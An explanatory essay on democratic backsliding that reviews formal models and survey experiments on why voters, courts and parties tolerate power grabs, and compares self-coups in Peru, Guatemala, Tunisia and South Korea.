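In an invented example, a voter values the incumbent's government at 6 per term and the current challenger's at 4. If she keeps the incumbent, he will entrench himself and she will get 6 in each of the next two terms, or 12 in total. If she removes him, she gets 4 now. Next term she has a chance p of getting a new candidate she values at 10, and otherwise gets 4 again, so removing him is worth 8 + 6p. She should therefore vote for the worse government today if p is more than two thirds. But if she valued the incumbent at 8 per term, keeping him would be worth 16, and removing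 him at most 14, so she would let him entrench himself.

The second case leads to what Luo and Przeworski call populism, one of two routes to backsliding. Citizens find the incumbent so appealing that they see little use in being able to replace him, and they knowingly consent as he weakens democracy. The other route, which they call polarization, begins with an incumbent so unpopular that citizens will oppose him whoever the challenger is. Behaving well wouldn't keep him in office, so his only hope is to rig the system. Citizens expect this, which gives them another reason to vote against him.

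Democracy is safest when citizens find neither side very attractive or very unattractive. Luo and Przeworski add that citizens have to let an appealing incumbent gain some security in office. If they resisted every small advantage, he would have less to lose from a serious power grab.

Only the populist route involves public acceptance. Venezuela seems to have followed that route first, when Chávez packed the supreme court after winning the recall vote, and then the other route, when Maduro lost the legislature and stripped it of its powers. Maduro lost public support but stayed in office because voting could no longer remove him. A theory that voters consent to power grabs can help explain why he had such a pliable court, but it hardly explains how he used it.

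People may also consent out of fear. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Gratton and Lee in which voters value liberty but think that only an authoritarian leader can handle a serious threat, such as terrorism or invasion. They elect one when the danger seems great enough. Once in office, he can censor the news to make the danger look greater than it is. Voters who sincerely chose him may then keep him in power long after they would have removed him had they been well informed.

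### Why courts and parties give way

Voters act only every few years, but judges and politicians can resist sooner. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* argues from twelve cases that backsliding has less to do with voters abandoning a democracy that failed to deliver than with a failure to constrain ambitious leaders. Several models explain why officials who could constrain a leader may choose not to.

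In *Executive Absolutism*, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2020) model a court that wants to limit the executive but also wants the government to be able to handle emergencies. Executive authority ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (full control of some policy area). In each period, the executive claims a little more. If the court agrees, the new level becomes a precedent it can't reverse. If the court refuses, authority stays at its existing level forever.

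In a quiet year, the court would rather refuse the executive more power. But a small enough increase does almost no harm, while refusing it would leave every later government unable to respond to a disaster that required more power. The court therefore always agrees to some increase, and the executive never asks for more than the court will accept. Authority eventually reaches 1, even though the court foresaw this from the start.

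The increases don't get steadily larger. An executive who already has a lot of power can handle most emergencies, so the court has less reason to grant more. After a modest grant, the court still worries about leaving the government too weak, and may agree to a much bigger claim next time. Howell and colleagues find that the result holds even if the court can refuse one claim without ruling out all later ones. Alternation between rival parties prevents these increases only if incumbents are quite likely to lose, because a president otherwise has little reason to fear what a successor would do with the new powers.

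The result requires the strong assumption that the court sees some chance, however tiny, of a crisis so severe that the court would grant full authority permanently. If the court values next year at nine tenths of this year, such a crisis has to raise the level of authority the court considers ideal by more than 10, on a scale where full authority is 1. Judges who never expected anything that extreme might refuse to grant full authority. The model also doesn't establish how quickly authority would expand, which matters because an expansion over two centuries is a different problem from one over three years.

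Turkey's Constitutional Court behaved somewhat like the court in the model when it declined to review the emergency decrees in 2016. But the ruling followed that summer's mass suspensions of judges, so fear could explain it just as well. Cecilia Sosa's remark about suicide and murder in Venezuela likewise described judges who expected to lose whatever they did.

Politicians in the leader's own party have a different reason not to resist him. *Charismatic Leaders and Democratic Backsliding* (Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik, 2023) models a party whose leader has started to undermine democracy. The party can end the threat by removing him, but it then loses the votes he attracts. If it keeps him, democracy may collapse.

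Suppose a ruling party has a 60 percent chance of winning the next election with its leader and a 40 percent chance without him. If the party keeps him, it also runs a 20 percent risk that he will end democracy before the election, leaving the party in power under a dictator. Removing him leaves a 60 percent chance of an opposition government. Keeping him lowers that chance to 32 percent, because the opposition wins only if democracy survives and the party then loses. Keeping him therefore reduces the risk of an opposition government by 28 points but adds a 20-point risk of dictatorship. The party will keep him unless it thinks dictatorship is at least 1.4 times as bad as losing to the opposition. If he attracted no extra votes, that threshold would be 0.6, so a party that thought the two outcomes equally bad would remove him.

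Polarization makes the party more reluctant to act, because it sees an opposition government as a worse outcome. But a very popular leader may be safe even without polarization. Hollyer and colleagues also predict that charisma matters more in stable democracies, where the party still expects to face voters at the next election and needs someone who can win.

Their data on democracies from 1950 to 2020 fit these predictions. Democracy was weaker and more likely to break down under leaders with no experience in national politics, and these leaders' parties were more illiberal and more subservient. But political inexperience is a crude measure of charisma. Voters often turn to outsiders when established parties are already collapsing, and that collapse could itself weaken democracy. Orbán, who had already been prime minister once before 2010, would also count as an insider by this measure.

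*The Origins of Elected Strongmen* argues that parties built mainly to advance one person's career lack both the incentive and the capacity to resist that leader. Legislators in such a party may owe the leader their seats and have no local following of their own. They may privately think the leader has gone too far but stay silent, and their silence can look like consent.

Opposing parties can sometimes restrain each other. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021), in *Democracy by Deterrence*, start from the fact that no constitution covers everything, so a governing party always has some legal ways to tilt elections. In their model, two parties take turns in office. Each holds back because it expects that if it tilts the rules, the other will retaliate as soon as it can, and both will then tilt them forever.

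According to Grillo and colleagues' account of the model, this truce holds only if neither party can gain much from tilting and both can gain about the same. If one could gain a 20-point advantage and the other only 2, the stronger party would have little reason to fear revenge. Hungary in 2010 was an extreme case, because Fidesz could rewrite the whole constitution alone and no rival was likely to win the two-thirds majority it would need to retaliate in kind.

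The United States has recently had a dispute of this sort over gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favor one party. After Republicans in Texas redrew the state's districts, California's voters approved a retaliatory plan in a referendum. Svolik notes that nearly everyone tells pollsters they hate gerrymandering, so voters on both sides knew what they were accepting. He regrets the escalation but thinks retaliation may deter parties from starting such fights. It may also lead voters to believe that their own side's abuses are justified, which would make a power grab easier for the next leader.

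### Leaders who gain by backing down

In Svolik's model, a leader always loses some support for attacking democracy. Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, model voters' relief and find that an attack can instead increase a leader's support because most voters dislike it.

Suppose a leader threatens democratic norms, and a voter is neutral about his policies. She loses 1 if he carries out his threat in full and 0.2 if he mostly backs down. After the threat, she thinks both are equally likely, so she expects to lose 0.6. If he backs down, she is 0.4 better off than she feared. If she gives that relief as much weight as the actual loss, her overall judgment of him is 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, compared with 0 if he had never made the threat.

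If he carries out the threat instead, disappointment increases her loss from 1 to 1.4. The tactic therefore suits a leader who never wanted to carry out the threat, and it works only while voters are unsure whether he wants to. Grillo and Prato argue that weak party programs and direct communication through social media increase this uncertainty.

Their main example is Matteo Salvini, who became Italy's deputy prime minister in 2018. He clashed with the president over the choice of finance minister, threatened to remove a journalist's police protection and opened investigations into judges who had ruled against him. In the end the rulings stood, the journalist kept his guards and a less controversial minister took office. Salvini's approval rose by nine points during the clash with the president, and support for his party almost doubled in little over a year. But he also entered government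 between the polls taken before and after that clash, and new ministers are often popular at first. His hard line on immigration could explain much of the later rise.

Polarization also has a different effect in this model. It can make attacks on democracy rarer, because committed partisans judge the leader mainly on policy and he gains less from frightening and then reassuring them. But partisans are also slower to punish him for going further, so the attacks that do happen may be more severe.

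### Telling acceptance from resignation

A citizen who does nothing about a power grab may prefer the leader to his rivals, or may want him gone but see no way to remove him. Only the first kind of citizen accepts the power grab. The coordination view describes the second kind, who is resigned to it.

Adam Przeworski, who coauthored the two-route model, suggests how resignation can look like acceptance. He argues in Gultasli's interview *Professor Przeworski* that a regime is legitimate when people see no organized alternative to it. They go along with it because they see little chance of changing it, and they stop thinking about other systems. Once a real alternative appears, that acquiescence can end quickly, as it did in communist Europe.

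People in the two groups should therefore react differently when their options change.

| What changes | Someone who accepts the leader | Someone who is resigned |
|---|---|---|
| A strong challenger appears, with policies she dislikes | Stays with the leader | May vote against him |
| A challenger appears with policies like the leader's, but no chance of winning | May switch | Probably does nothing |
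| She can give her opinion anonymously | Still prefers the leader | Says she wants him gone |

Magyar's rise can't separate the two explanations, because he offered Hungarians a challenger who was close to Orbán on policy and could also win.

Election results alone can't separate them either. Manipulation inflates the incumbent's count. In the polarized version of the example from Svolik's model, where µ is 0.25, the incumbent officially wins about 56 percent of the vote with the support of only 44 percent of voters. Results also leave out the views of people who don't vote. A boycott gave Chávez's allies every seat in 2005, though not every Venezuelan supported them. Even an honest count of secret ballots doesn't show why people voted as they did, including whether they thought the opposition too weak to govern.

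When Turkey's election board annulled the 2019 Istanbul mayoral election, the same candidates faced the same electorate again within months. Grillo and colleagues report that Svolik used the rerun to study how voters punished the ruling AKP. The opposition gained more from its own higher turnout, and from AKP voters who stayed home, than from people who switched sides. The AKP supporters who stayed home behaved like voters who disliked the annulment but found the challenger too far from their own politics to support. The opposition's extra voters had sat out the first election, so it would have been wrong to read their absence as acceptance. However, annulling an election is unusually blatant, so the rerun is weak evidence of how the same people would have responded to a new rule for appointing judges.

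Surveys can reduce the fear that distorts people's answers. In a list experiment, respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and a random half see a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with that statement, without revealing any individual's answer. Svolik cites a study by Frye and colleagues that used this method in Russia in early 2015 and put genuine support for Vladimir Putin at around 80 percent. That makes it hard to argue that most Russians were merely hiding their opposition. But respondents judge a leader against the rivals they know about, so an incumbent can raise even his sincere approval by jailing or silencing the credible ones.

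## Survey experiments on whether voters notice and punish abuses

The three explanations predict different behavior from people who learn of an abuse of power. If power grabs succeed because the leader's aim is hidden, people should misjudge abuses but turn against him once someone explains what he is doing. If people accept power grabs, they should recognize an abuse and vote for the offender anyway. If they cannot coordinate, they should object in private but act only when they learn that others will.

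Political scientists have tested parts of these predictions with survey experiments, in which randomly assigned groups read slightly different stories and then answer the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from the difference between the stories.

### Voting for the offender anyway

In *Democracy in America*, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik gave 1,691 American voters a series of choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature in August and September 2018. Each candidate had a party, a profession, two policies and several other traits. In some pairs, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore unfavorable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The descriptions avoided loaded words like "gerrymandering", so respondents had to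 spot the problem themselves.

An undemocratic position lowered a candidate's vote share from 50 percent to 38.3 percent on average. But the researchers assigned parties and policies at random, so many candidates were unlike any real politician. When the two candidates resembled those in real elections, the penalty was only 3.5 points. A candidate who would otherwise have won 54 percent of the vote could take an undemocratic position and still win. Respondents punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes than for undemocratic positions.

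Partisans were reluctant to switch sides. When candidates from different parties both behaved democratically, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When that candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8 percent still did, which means about 13 percent of the candidate's supporters deserted him. Centrists were much less forgiving. Graham and Svolik calculate that an undemocratic candidate would lose 12.9 points in an electorate made up only of people who saw little difference between the candidates' policies. Among those with the strongest preferences, the loss would be 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

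Having to switch parties to punish an abuse can't be the whole explanation, though. In contests between two candidates of the same party, voters could punish an abuse without helping the other side, but the penalty was only slightly larger, at 13.3 points instead of 10.4. The candidate's own partisans were again the most lenient. Graham and Svolik had to add a partisan double standard to their model to account for this.

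As in Svolik's other surveys, most respondents knew that the practices they forgave were undemocratic. The vast majority had rated the same practices as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier. This is the strongest experimental evidence for the acceptance view.

Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, Montana's 2017 special election for the US House of Representatives. The day before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Many Montanans had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast in person the next day. Voters crossed party lines to punish Gianforte only in politically moderate precincts, and he won. An assault is not a power grab, but unlike participants in a survey experiment, these voters were choosing someone who would actually represent them.

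### Partisans who redefine the abuse

Graham and Svolik's respondents rated the practices with no party or policy attached to them. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2022) asked whether people still recognize an abuse when it serves a cause they support.

In late 2020, about 3,300 Americans each read four short stories about an unnamed senator who behaved either normally or undemocratically, for either a left-wing or a right-wing cause. In one right-wing story, the senator proposed lower taxes and lower spending on the long-term unemployed. In the undemocratic version, he also wanted to bar all labor union leaders from running for Congress for ten years. In the left-wing story, the senator proposed higher taxes and spending, and the undemocratic version had him wanting to bar business leaders instead. Respondents rated on a five-point scale whether the senator had made the country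 more or less democratic.

| Who was judging | Called right-wing abuses highly undemocratic | Called left-wing abuses highly undemocratic |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing respondents | 62% | 36% |
| Right-wing respondents | 27% | 51% |

People also condemned ordinary politics when they disliked the policy. Forty-eight percent of right-wing respondents said a senator's normal left-wing behavior made the country much less democratic. Krishnarajan estimates that 66 percent of respondents belonged to groups that rated an abuse by their own side as at least as democratic as normal behavior by the other. That figure is based on the average answers of people with similar politics, so it doesn't mean that two thirds of individuals were this biased.

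Krishnarajan repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies in February 2021. The same pattern appeared in most of the countries. It was somewhat weaker in Eastern Europe, including Hungary, than in the large Western democracies, and inconsistent in Israel.

These people misjudged abuses, as the hidden-aim view predicts, but apparently not because they lacked information. Partisans disagreed more about proposals to ban opponents from protesting or running for office than about smaller offenses, such as keeping unfriendly journalists out of a press conference. If ambiguity were the problem, they should have disagreed least about the most blatant abuses. The comparison isn't perfect, because the policy stakes were also higher in the proposals. Most people care more about a proposal to cut immigration than about a dinner with an anti-immigration group,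 which was one of the milder stories.

The results also weaken the claim that voters knowingly trade democracy for policy. Someone who calls a practice undemocratic in the abstract may stop seeing it that way a few weeks later, when her own candidate proposes it. But researchers can't easily tell whether her belief has changed or she is just giving a partisan answer. Krishnarajan tried to address this by first asking respondents whether they approved of the senator, so that they could express their feelings before judging whether he was democratic. That could have backfired, because people who had just approved of him may have called him democratic to be consistent. Other evidence suggests that voters still recognize much undemocratic behavior. In experiments by Frederiksen, cited in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung 2025), partisans could identify it in politicians they agreed with,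 but often voted for those politicians anyway.

### What Hungarians thought of their new election rules

The Hungarian election of April 2014 was the first under the rules that Fidesz had written for itself. Ahlquist, Ichino and colleagues (2018), in *How do voters perceive changes to the rules of the game?*, used that election to study people whose own government was changing the rules. The figures below come from their 2015 preliminary draft of the study, *Slouching towards Authoritarianism?*.

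The researchers surveyed 3,000 Hungarians online in the week before the vote, and half of them again a few weeks later. In the first survey, 89 percent had heard of changes to the electoral system. Hungarians as a whole were probably less well informed, because 92 percent of the sample said they would probably or surely vote, while actual turnout was about 62 percent. People who had heard of the changes also may not have understood them. *Hungarians go to the polls today* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) notes that the effect on how votes became seats was not immediately clear to voters.

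A random third of respondents then read a few facts about the reforms, such as the smaller parliament and the new district boundaries. Another third read the same facts, plus statements that Fidesz had made the changes and that the opposition had rejected some of them. The rest read nothing. Everyone then rated how the reforms affected the fairness and legitimacy of elections, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better).

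The version with only the bare facts lowered the average rating by 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. The version that mentioned Fidesz and the opposition lowered it by 0.17. The whole effect came from people who weren't planning to vote for Fidesz. Fidesz supporters thought the reforms had made elections fairer, and neither version changed their minds.

After the election, the researchers also told some people that Fidesz had kept its two-thirds majority with a much smaller share of the vote than in 2010. By then, opinions of the reforms had become more negative in every group, including those who had read nothing. Opinions shifted about 0.1 points further among people who read both the result and a reminder of the opposition's protests.

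The facts alone barely affected anyone, which is a problem for the hidden-aim view. But people learned from the first message only that the district boundaries had changed, not how the new ones favored Fidesz, and a clearer explanation might have worked better. Much like Krishnarajan's partisans, Fidesz voters called the reforms fair rather than unfair but worthwhile, so the acceptance view doesn't fit perfectly either.

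### Excuses that few people noticed

Leaders who weaken democracy often claim to be protecting it. The hidden-aim view suggests that such claims make their purpose harder to recognize. *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) tested whether these claims work.

Just before the 2024 presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a short news article about a state law that let an official appoint special election commissioners and order new elections if they found wrongdoing. The article attributed the law to either Democrats or Republicans. A party spokesperson declined to comment, claimed a mandate from voters, or said the law would stop the other party from stealing elections. In every version, an opposition politician and a nonpartisan group condemned the law.

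The excuses barely changed support for the law. On a scale from 0 to 1, the claim of a mandate raised support by 0.004 and the warning about the other party by 0.01, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Support was 0.10 higher when the respondent's own party had passed the law.

Many readers also missed basic facts in the article they had just read. Only 56 percent could say which party had passed the law, and 59 percent could identify the reason the party gave. People can therefore miss an abuse through inattention, even when the leader does nothing to disguise it. But attention may not make people more protective of democracy. Among those who got such questions right, the gap in support between their own party's law and the other party's grew to 0.27. That comparison is less reliable than the main result because attentive readers may differ from the rest in other ways.

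Bor and Mazepus then ran a similar experiment with 2,000 Poles, using a law that gave the government more control of public media. This time they asked people who failed the factual questions to read the article again. Respondents also chose their most and least liked parties from a list, which probably explains why the partisan gap doubled to 0.20. The warning about the other party now raised support by 0.04, and by 0.08 among supporters of the party that had passed the law.

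So democratic excuses seem to help a leader mainly with people who already support him, and not by much. Longer-term deception could still be more effective. The readers saw one excuse once, alongside two critics, while a government that controls television can repeat its version for years without letting critics speak.

### Mild steps first or severe steps first

Most of these experiments show people a single abuse, but executive aggrandizement happens in steps. In January 2024, Yeung asked 4,234 American adults to imagine a governor of their own state who shared their party and policy views. (Independents got a governor from a randomly chosen party.) Participants then read about six actions the governor took at three-month intervals, and said after each one whether they would vote to recall him (remove him before his term ended). Yeung preregistered the analysis plan, which makes it harder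 to pick out favorable results afterwards.

Three groups read about the same six abuses, one from mildest to most severe, one in the reverse order, and one in a mixed order. A separate survey had ranked the abuses by how harmful the public thought they were. The mildest barred election officials from accepting money from nonpartisan charities that help run elections, and the most severe was a proposal to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission. A fourth group read about a governor who did controversial but democratic things, such as vetoing a bill or delaying the budget.

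| Order of the governor's actions | Chance of a first vote to recall in any period, compared with the democratic governor | Never voted to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mild to severe | 37% higher | 18–19% |
| Mixed | 43% higher | 18–19% |
| Severe to mild | 81% higher | 18–19% |
| Controversial but democratic | | 40% |

The order of the abuses affected when people turned against the governor, but not how many eventually did. After the first action, 30 percent of respondents voted for recall if the governor had started with the mildest abuse, compared with 52 percent if the governor had started with the most severe. After two actions, 46 and 68 percent had voted for recall at least once. Respondents in the experiment could still remove the governor after every step, so starting with the mildest abuse only delayed their opposition. A real leader could use that delay to entrench himself, as Capoccia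 warns.

These results support the idea that a closet autocrat should start small. They count against Grillo and Prato's suggestion that a leader can gain by alarming voters and then reassuring them, at least when he has carried out the alarming act and not just threatened it. Yeung offers two explanations for the difference in timing. A severe first act may make people suspicious of everything that follows. Or people may add up the abuses until they have had enough, which happens sooner if the worst ones come first. If the second explanation is right, a mild start can work even when nobody is misled about the governor's aims. The mixed order protected the governor about as well as the gradual one, so he may not need a careful plan as long as he avoids opening with his worst act.

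Yeung's respondents look much more willing to defend democracy than Graham and Svolik's. More than four in five eventually voted against a governor from their own side, and strong dislike of the other party made people only slightly more loyal to him. But they didn't have to choose an opponent and didn't know who would replace the governor, so they didn't have to weigh democracy against policies they didn't want.

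Respondents may also have voted for a recall more readily because they were repeatedly offered the choice. Sixty percent voted at least once to remove the governor who shared their politics and had done nothing undemocratic, whereas real voters have recalled only two American governors. The difference between the groups is therefore more informative than the totals. It suggests that the abuses turned about 21 percent of respondents from loyal supporters into people who would vote to remove the governor.

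### What people expect of each other

None of these five survey experiments varied what respondents thought other citizens would do, so they provide only indirect evidence about the coordination view. Like a secret ballot, a survey lets people reject a politician without relying on anyone else. Graham and Svolik's results therefore suggest that many voters would let abuses pass even if coordination were easy. Yeung's results are more compatible with the coordination view, because they suggest that many of a leader's own supporters might privately be willing to remove him.

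The Hungarian study came closest to telling people about each other's views. Learning that the opposition had rejected the reforms made people who weren't Fidesz voters more critical of those reforms. But they may just have been following parties they trusted, and the study measured their opinions, not their willingness to protest.

Bor and Mazepus also cite work by Braley and colleagues on the "subversion dilemma", in which even people who value democracy support undemocratic measures because they fear that the other party will subvert it first. This resembles the breakdown of the truce between parties in Helmke and colleagues' model, except that voters rather than politicians lose faith in the truce. Correcting an exaggerated fear of the other side could therefore make people more willing to restrain their own party, though it wouldn't tell them whether enough of their allies would turn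 up to a protest.

Cason and Mui's laboratory game and the Hong Kong march experiment did vary what people expected of each other. Signals of support encouraged resistance in the game, but news of a bigger turnout made students less likely to join the march. Unlike the game, the march carried real risks, though the students were not deciding whether to desert an elected leader they had supported. The two results suggest that knowing that others plan to take part encourages a person to join when her participation is clearly needed, as it was in the game with only two responders, but may discourage her when she is one of thousands.

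### A study that could separate the explanations

The main results point in different directions.

| Result | View it favors |
|---|---|
| Most people recognize an abuse, but few desert their own party's candidate over it (*Democracy in America*) | Acceptance |
| Partisans excuse the same abuse when it serves their cause, especially if it is blatant (Krishnarajan) | A form of acceptance in which people persuade themselves that nothing is wrong |
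| Facts about new election rules change few minds, and none among the ruling party's voters (Ahlquist and colleagues) | Neither a hidden aim nor knowing acceptance |
| Almost half of readers can't say which party passed a law (Bor and Mazepus) | Failed detection, through inattention |
| Starting with mild abuses delays punishment (Yeung) | A hidden aim, unless people are just adding up abuses |
| Most of a governor's supporters eventually vote to remove him when they needn't choose a replacement (Yeung) | Coordination, if these people would hesitate to act alone |

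The experiments share some weaknesses. All except the Hungarian survey and the Montana election use invented politicians, to whom respondents have no long-standing loyalty. Respondents also risk nothing by defying the leader, whereas a Turkish teacher who signed a petition in 2016 could have lost her job. All the respondents are ordinary citizens, so the studies provide no evidence about judges, legislators and officers, whose behavior the coordination view explains best.

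A better test would recruit supporters of a real leader while his government was proposing a disputed law. The researchers would explain to a random half how the law would help him stay in power. Separately, they would tell a random half of all participants the true number of his other supporters who had already promised to sign a petition against it. Everyone would first give an anonymous opinion of the law and then get the chance to sign a petition under their own name. Some would see a petition asking only for the law to be withdrawn, and others would see one demanding that the leader resign.

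If his aim is hidden, the explanation should turn people against the law and lead more of them to sign. If they can't coordinate, most should already dislike the law in private, and learning that others have signed should persuade them to sign too. If they tolerate the law to keep him in power, they might sign the petition to withdraw it but not the one asking him to resign, however many others had signed. Partisans who had convinced themselves that the law was democratic would sign neither, and the explanation wouldn't change their minds.

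The Hong Kong result suggests that reporting the number of signatures could backfire, because people who hear that thousands have already signed may decide that the petition doesn't need them. The researchers could avoid this by setting a target in advance and telling people that the petition was close to reaching it. The same study would be much harder to run with officials. Hungary's Constitutional Court, for example, has only 15 judges, so a judge who admitted that she would defy the government if seven colleagues joined her could hardly count on staying anonymous.

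## Whether self-coups are easier to stop than gradual power grabs

A self-coup forces judges, generals and legislators, who rarely take part in survey experiments, to choose a side in public, often overnight. It also leaves little doubt about what the leader is doing. If small steps succeed because they never give opponents a public signal, a leader who closes parliament on television should meet more resistance and fail more often than one who moves gradually. If power grabs succeed because enough people accept them, the leader's popularity should matter more than how openly he seizes power.

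Presidents tried to shut down the legislature in Peru in 1992, Guatemala in 1993, Tunisia in 2021 and South Korea in 2024. All four announced what they were doing, but only the Peruvian and Tunisian presidents succeeded.

### Peru, April 1992

Alberto Fujimori had been president for less than two years, and his party held fewer than a fifth of the seats in the lower house. The economy was recovering from hyperinflation, and Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, was setting off bombs in Lima. For months he had accused Congress and the judges of obstructing him. The leaders of Congress didn't know of his plan, but the army command and his intelligence adviser, Vladimiro Montesinos, did, because they had to carry it out.

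Late on Sunday 5 April, Fujimori announced on television that he was "temporarily" dissolving Congress and reorganizing the courts. Tanks and soldiers surrounded Congress and the main courthouse. Troops entered newsrooms, confined the heads of both chambers to their homes and went to arrest former president Alan García, who escaped. The commanders of the armed forces and police publicly endorsed the president.

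Peruvians therefore all learned of the breach at the same time, from Fujimori himself. In polls by the firm Apoyo, more than 70 percent approved of closing Congress and almost 90 percent approved of overhauling the courts. Fujimori's approval rating rose from just over 50 percent to about 80 percent. Members of the dissolved Congress swore in a vice-president, Máximo San Román, as a rival president on 21 April, but he had no troops.

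Foreign governments resisted more strongly. The United States suspended most of its aid, and in May Fujimori promised the Organization of American States that Peru would elect a new congress to write a constitution. Two of the largest parties boycotted that election in November 1992, and Fujimori's allies won a majority, which gave him control of the legislature that foreign pressure had restored.

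### Guatemala, May and June 1993

A little over a year after Fujimori's success, President Jorge Serrano tried much the same thing in Guatemala. He had won a runoff in 1991 with 68 percent of the vote, but his party held only 18 of the 116 seats in Congress, and by May 1993 students and unions were protesting against him. On 25 May he suspended parts of the constitution and dissolved Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court. Police went to the home of the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, who escaped over the rooftops.

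The Constitutional Court acted first, declaring Serrano's measures void the same day, even though he had just abolished the court. The government put censors in newsrooms, so the newspaper Siglo Veintiuno (Twenty-First Century) renamed itself Siglo Catorce (Fourteenth Century) and blacked out the text it could not print. Readers learned little from it about the opposition, but they could all see that the news was being censored.

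Over the next few days, the electoral tribunal refused to organize the elections Serrano wanted. The United States suspended aid and threatened Guatemala's trade benefits. This alarmed business leaders, who joined unions and human rights groups in opposing him.

The army had gone along with Serrano at first. On 31 May the Constitutional Court asked the ministers in charge of the army and police to enforce its ruling, and on 1 June the high command withdrew its support. Serrano left the country. His vice-president tried to succeed him, but the court disqualified him too, and on 5 June Congress elected de León Carpio as president.

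Serrano's self-coup in Guatemala failed, while Fujimori's in Peru succeeded. Serrano had less support than Fujimori, and his generals had a week to watch his opponents grow in number. Contempt for legislators can't explain the different outcomes, because Guatemalans thought no better of their Congress than Peruvians did of theirs.

### Tunisia, July 2021

Kais Saied, a former law lecturer, won Tunisia's presidency in 2019 with 73 percent of the runoff vote. His opponents got an unusually specific warning in May 2021, when the news site Middle East Eye published a leaked memo to his chief of staff. It explained how Saied could take full control through Article 80, the constitution's emergency clause. Saied disowned the idea.

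He did it two months later, on 25 July. After a day of protests over the economy and the government's handling of the pandemic, Saied met army and police chiefs. He then announced on television that he was dismissing the prime minister, suspending parliament for 30 days and lifting its members' immunity from prosecution. He cited Article 80, although it required parliament to remain in session. Only a constitutional court could have overruled him, and Tunisia did not have one because its politicians had failed for years to agree on the judges.

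Large crowds came out that night to celebrate. At about 3 am the speaker of parliament, Rached Ghannouchi, tried to enter the building, and soldiers behind the locked gates turned him away. His supporters and Saied's threw stones at each other the next day, but Ghannouchi's party soon stepped back and called for dialogue. In a poll by Emrhod Consulting, 87 percent of respondents supported Saied's measures.

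Saied extended the 30 days indefinitely, and in September he began ruling by decree. In February 2022 he dissolved the council that supervised judges. On 30 March more than half of the members of parliament met online and voted to cancel his measures, and he dissolved parliament the same day. South Korea's legislators later defeated their president with a similar vote, but they held it within three hours, whereas the Tunisians had waited eight months.

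Saied's promise to stop after 30 days shows that people can be unsure of a leader's aim even when the breach is open. Everyone could see the soldiers at parliament, but Tunisians who wanted a short emergency and a new prime minister had some reason to think they were getting both.

### South Korea, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law without warning, but he had planned it for months. According to GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, planning began as early as March 2024, and the commanders of the units he would use met secretly with the defense minister and occasionally with Yoon. Yoon had appointed alumni of his old high school to key posts in the army, police and intelligence service. From July, opposition legislators publicly speculated that some of his military appointments were preparations for martial law.

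Few civilians in Yoon's camp seem to have known of his decision in advance. Just before going on air, he called 11 cabinet members to his office, and several later testified that he simply informed them of it, as Kim reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Prosecutors say he had at first called only six, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026). He apparently didn't secure the support of his party's leaders beforehand either, which John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, call very unusual for a self-coup.

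Yoon declared martial law on television at 10:27 pm on 3 December. The decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*. Nobody had declared martial law in South Korea for 45 years, but Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* calls its meaning "too obvious" from the country's history. Many older people remembered May 1980, when soldiers enforcing martial law killed protesters in the city of Gwangju.

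The leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon, condemned the declaration within the hour. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his rush to parliament and asked citizens to come and defend it. Viewers could see where to go and could assume that thousands of others were watching too. Many went, and they blocked soldiers from reaching the main hall while legislators climbed fences to get in.

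The legislators had an easier coordination problem than most opponents of a power grab. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the legislature's 300 members demand it, so everyone knew where to go, what to do and that 151 votes were needed. Just after 1 am, 190 members voted to end martial law and none voted against. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party, but the motion would have passed without them. Yoon agreed to lift martial law at about 4:30 am.

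Special forces and intelligence units secured the election commission's offices but reached the National Assembly late, which gave legislators time to enter. GIGA reports that some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled, while "significant elements" of the units complied. It argues that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded, so the result was closer than the unanimous vote suggests.

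Gallup Korea had put Yoon's approval at 19 percent the week before he declared martial law. Opinion was overwhelmingly against the declaration at first, but the consensus didn't last. His party boycotted the first impeachment vote on 7 December, and the second succeeded a week later only because some of its members broke ranks. Conservative groups began to justify the declaration, and in January a mob of Yoon's supporters stormed a courthouse. The Constitutional Court removed him unanimously on 4 April 2025. Within weeks of the declaration, partisans had reinterpreted even an act this blatant, much as respondents in Krishnarajan's survey experiments excused abuses by their own side. The vote to end martial law took place before they had time to do this.

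In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. It found that he had sent troops to paralyze parliament and arrest key politicians, but he says he only wanted to warn the opposition (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). Prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty, and it will rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

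In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against Yoon for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. In September an appeals court acquitted him of lying about the cabinet meeting. Prosecutors appealed, and the Supreme Court scheduled its ruling for 26 November, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court set to rule on ex-President Yoon's perjury charges* (2026).

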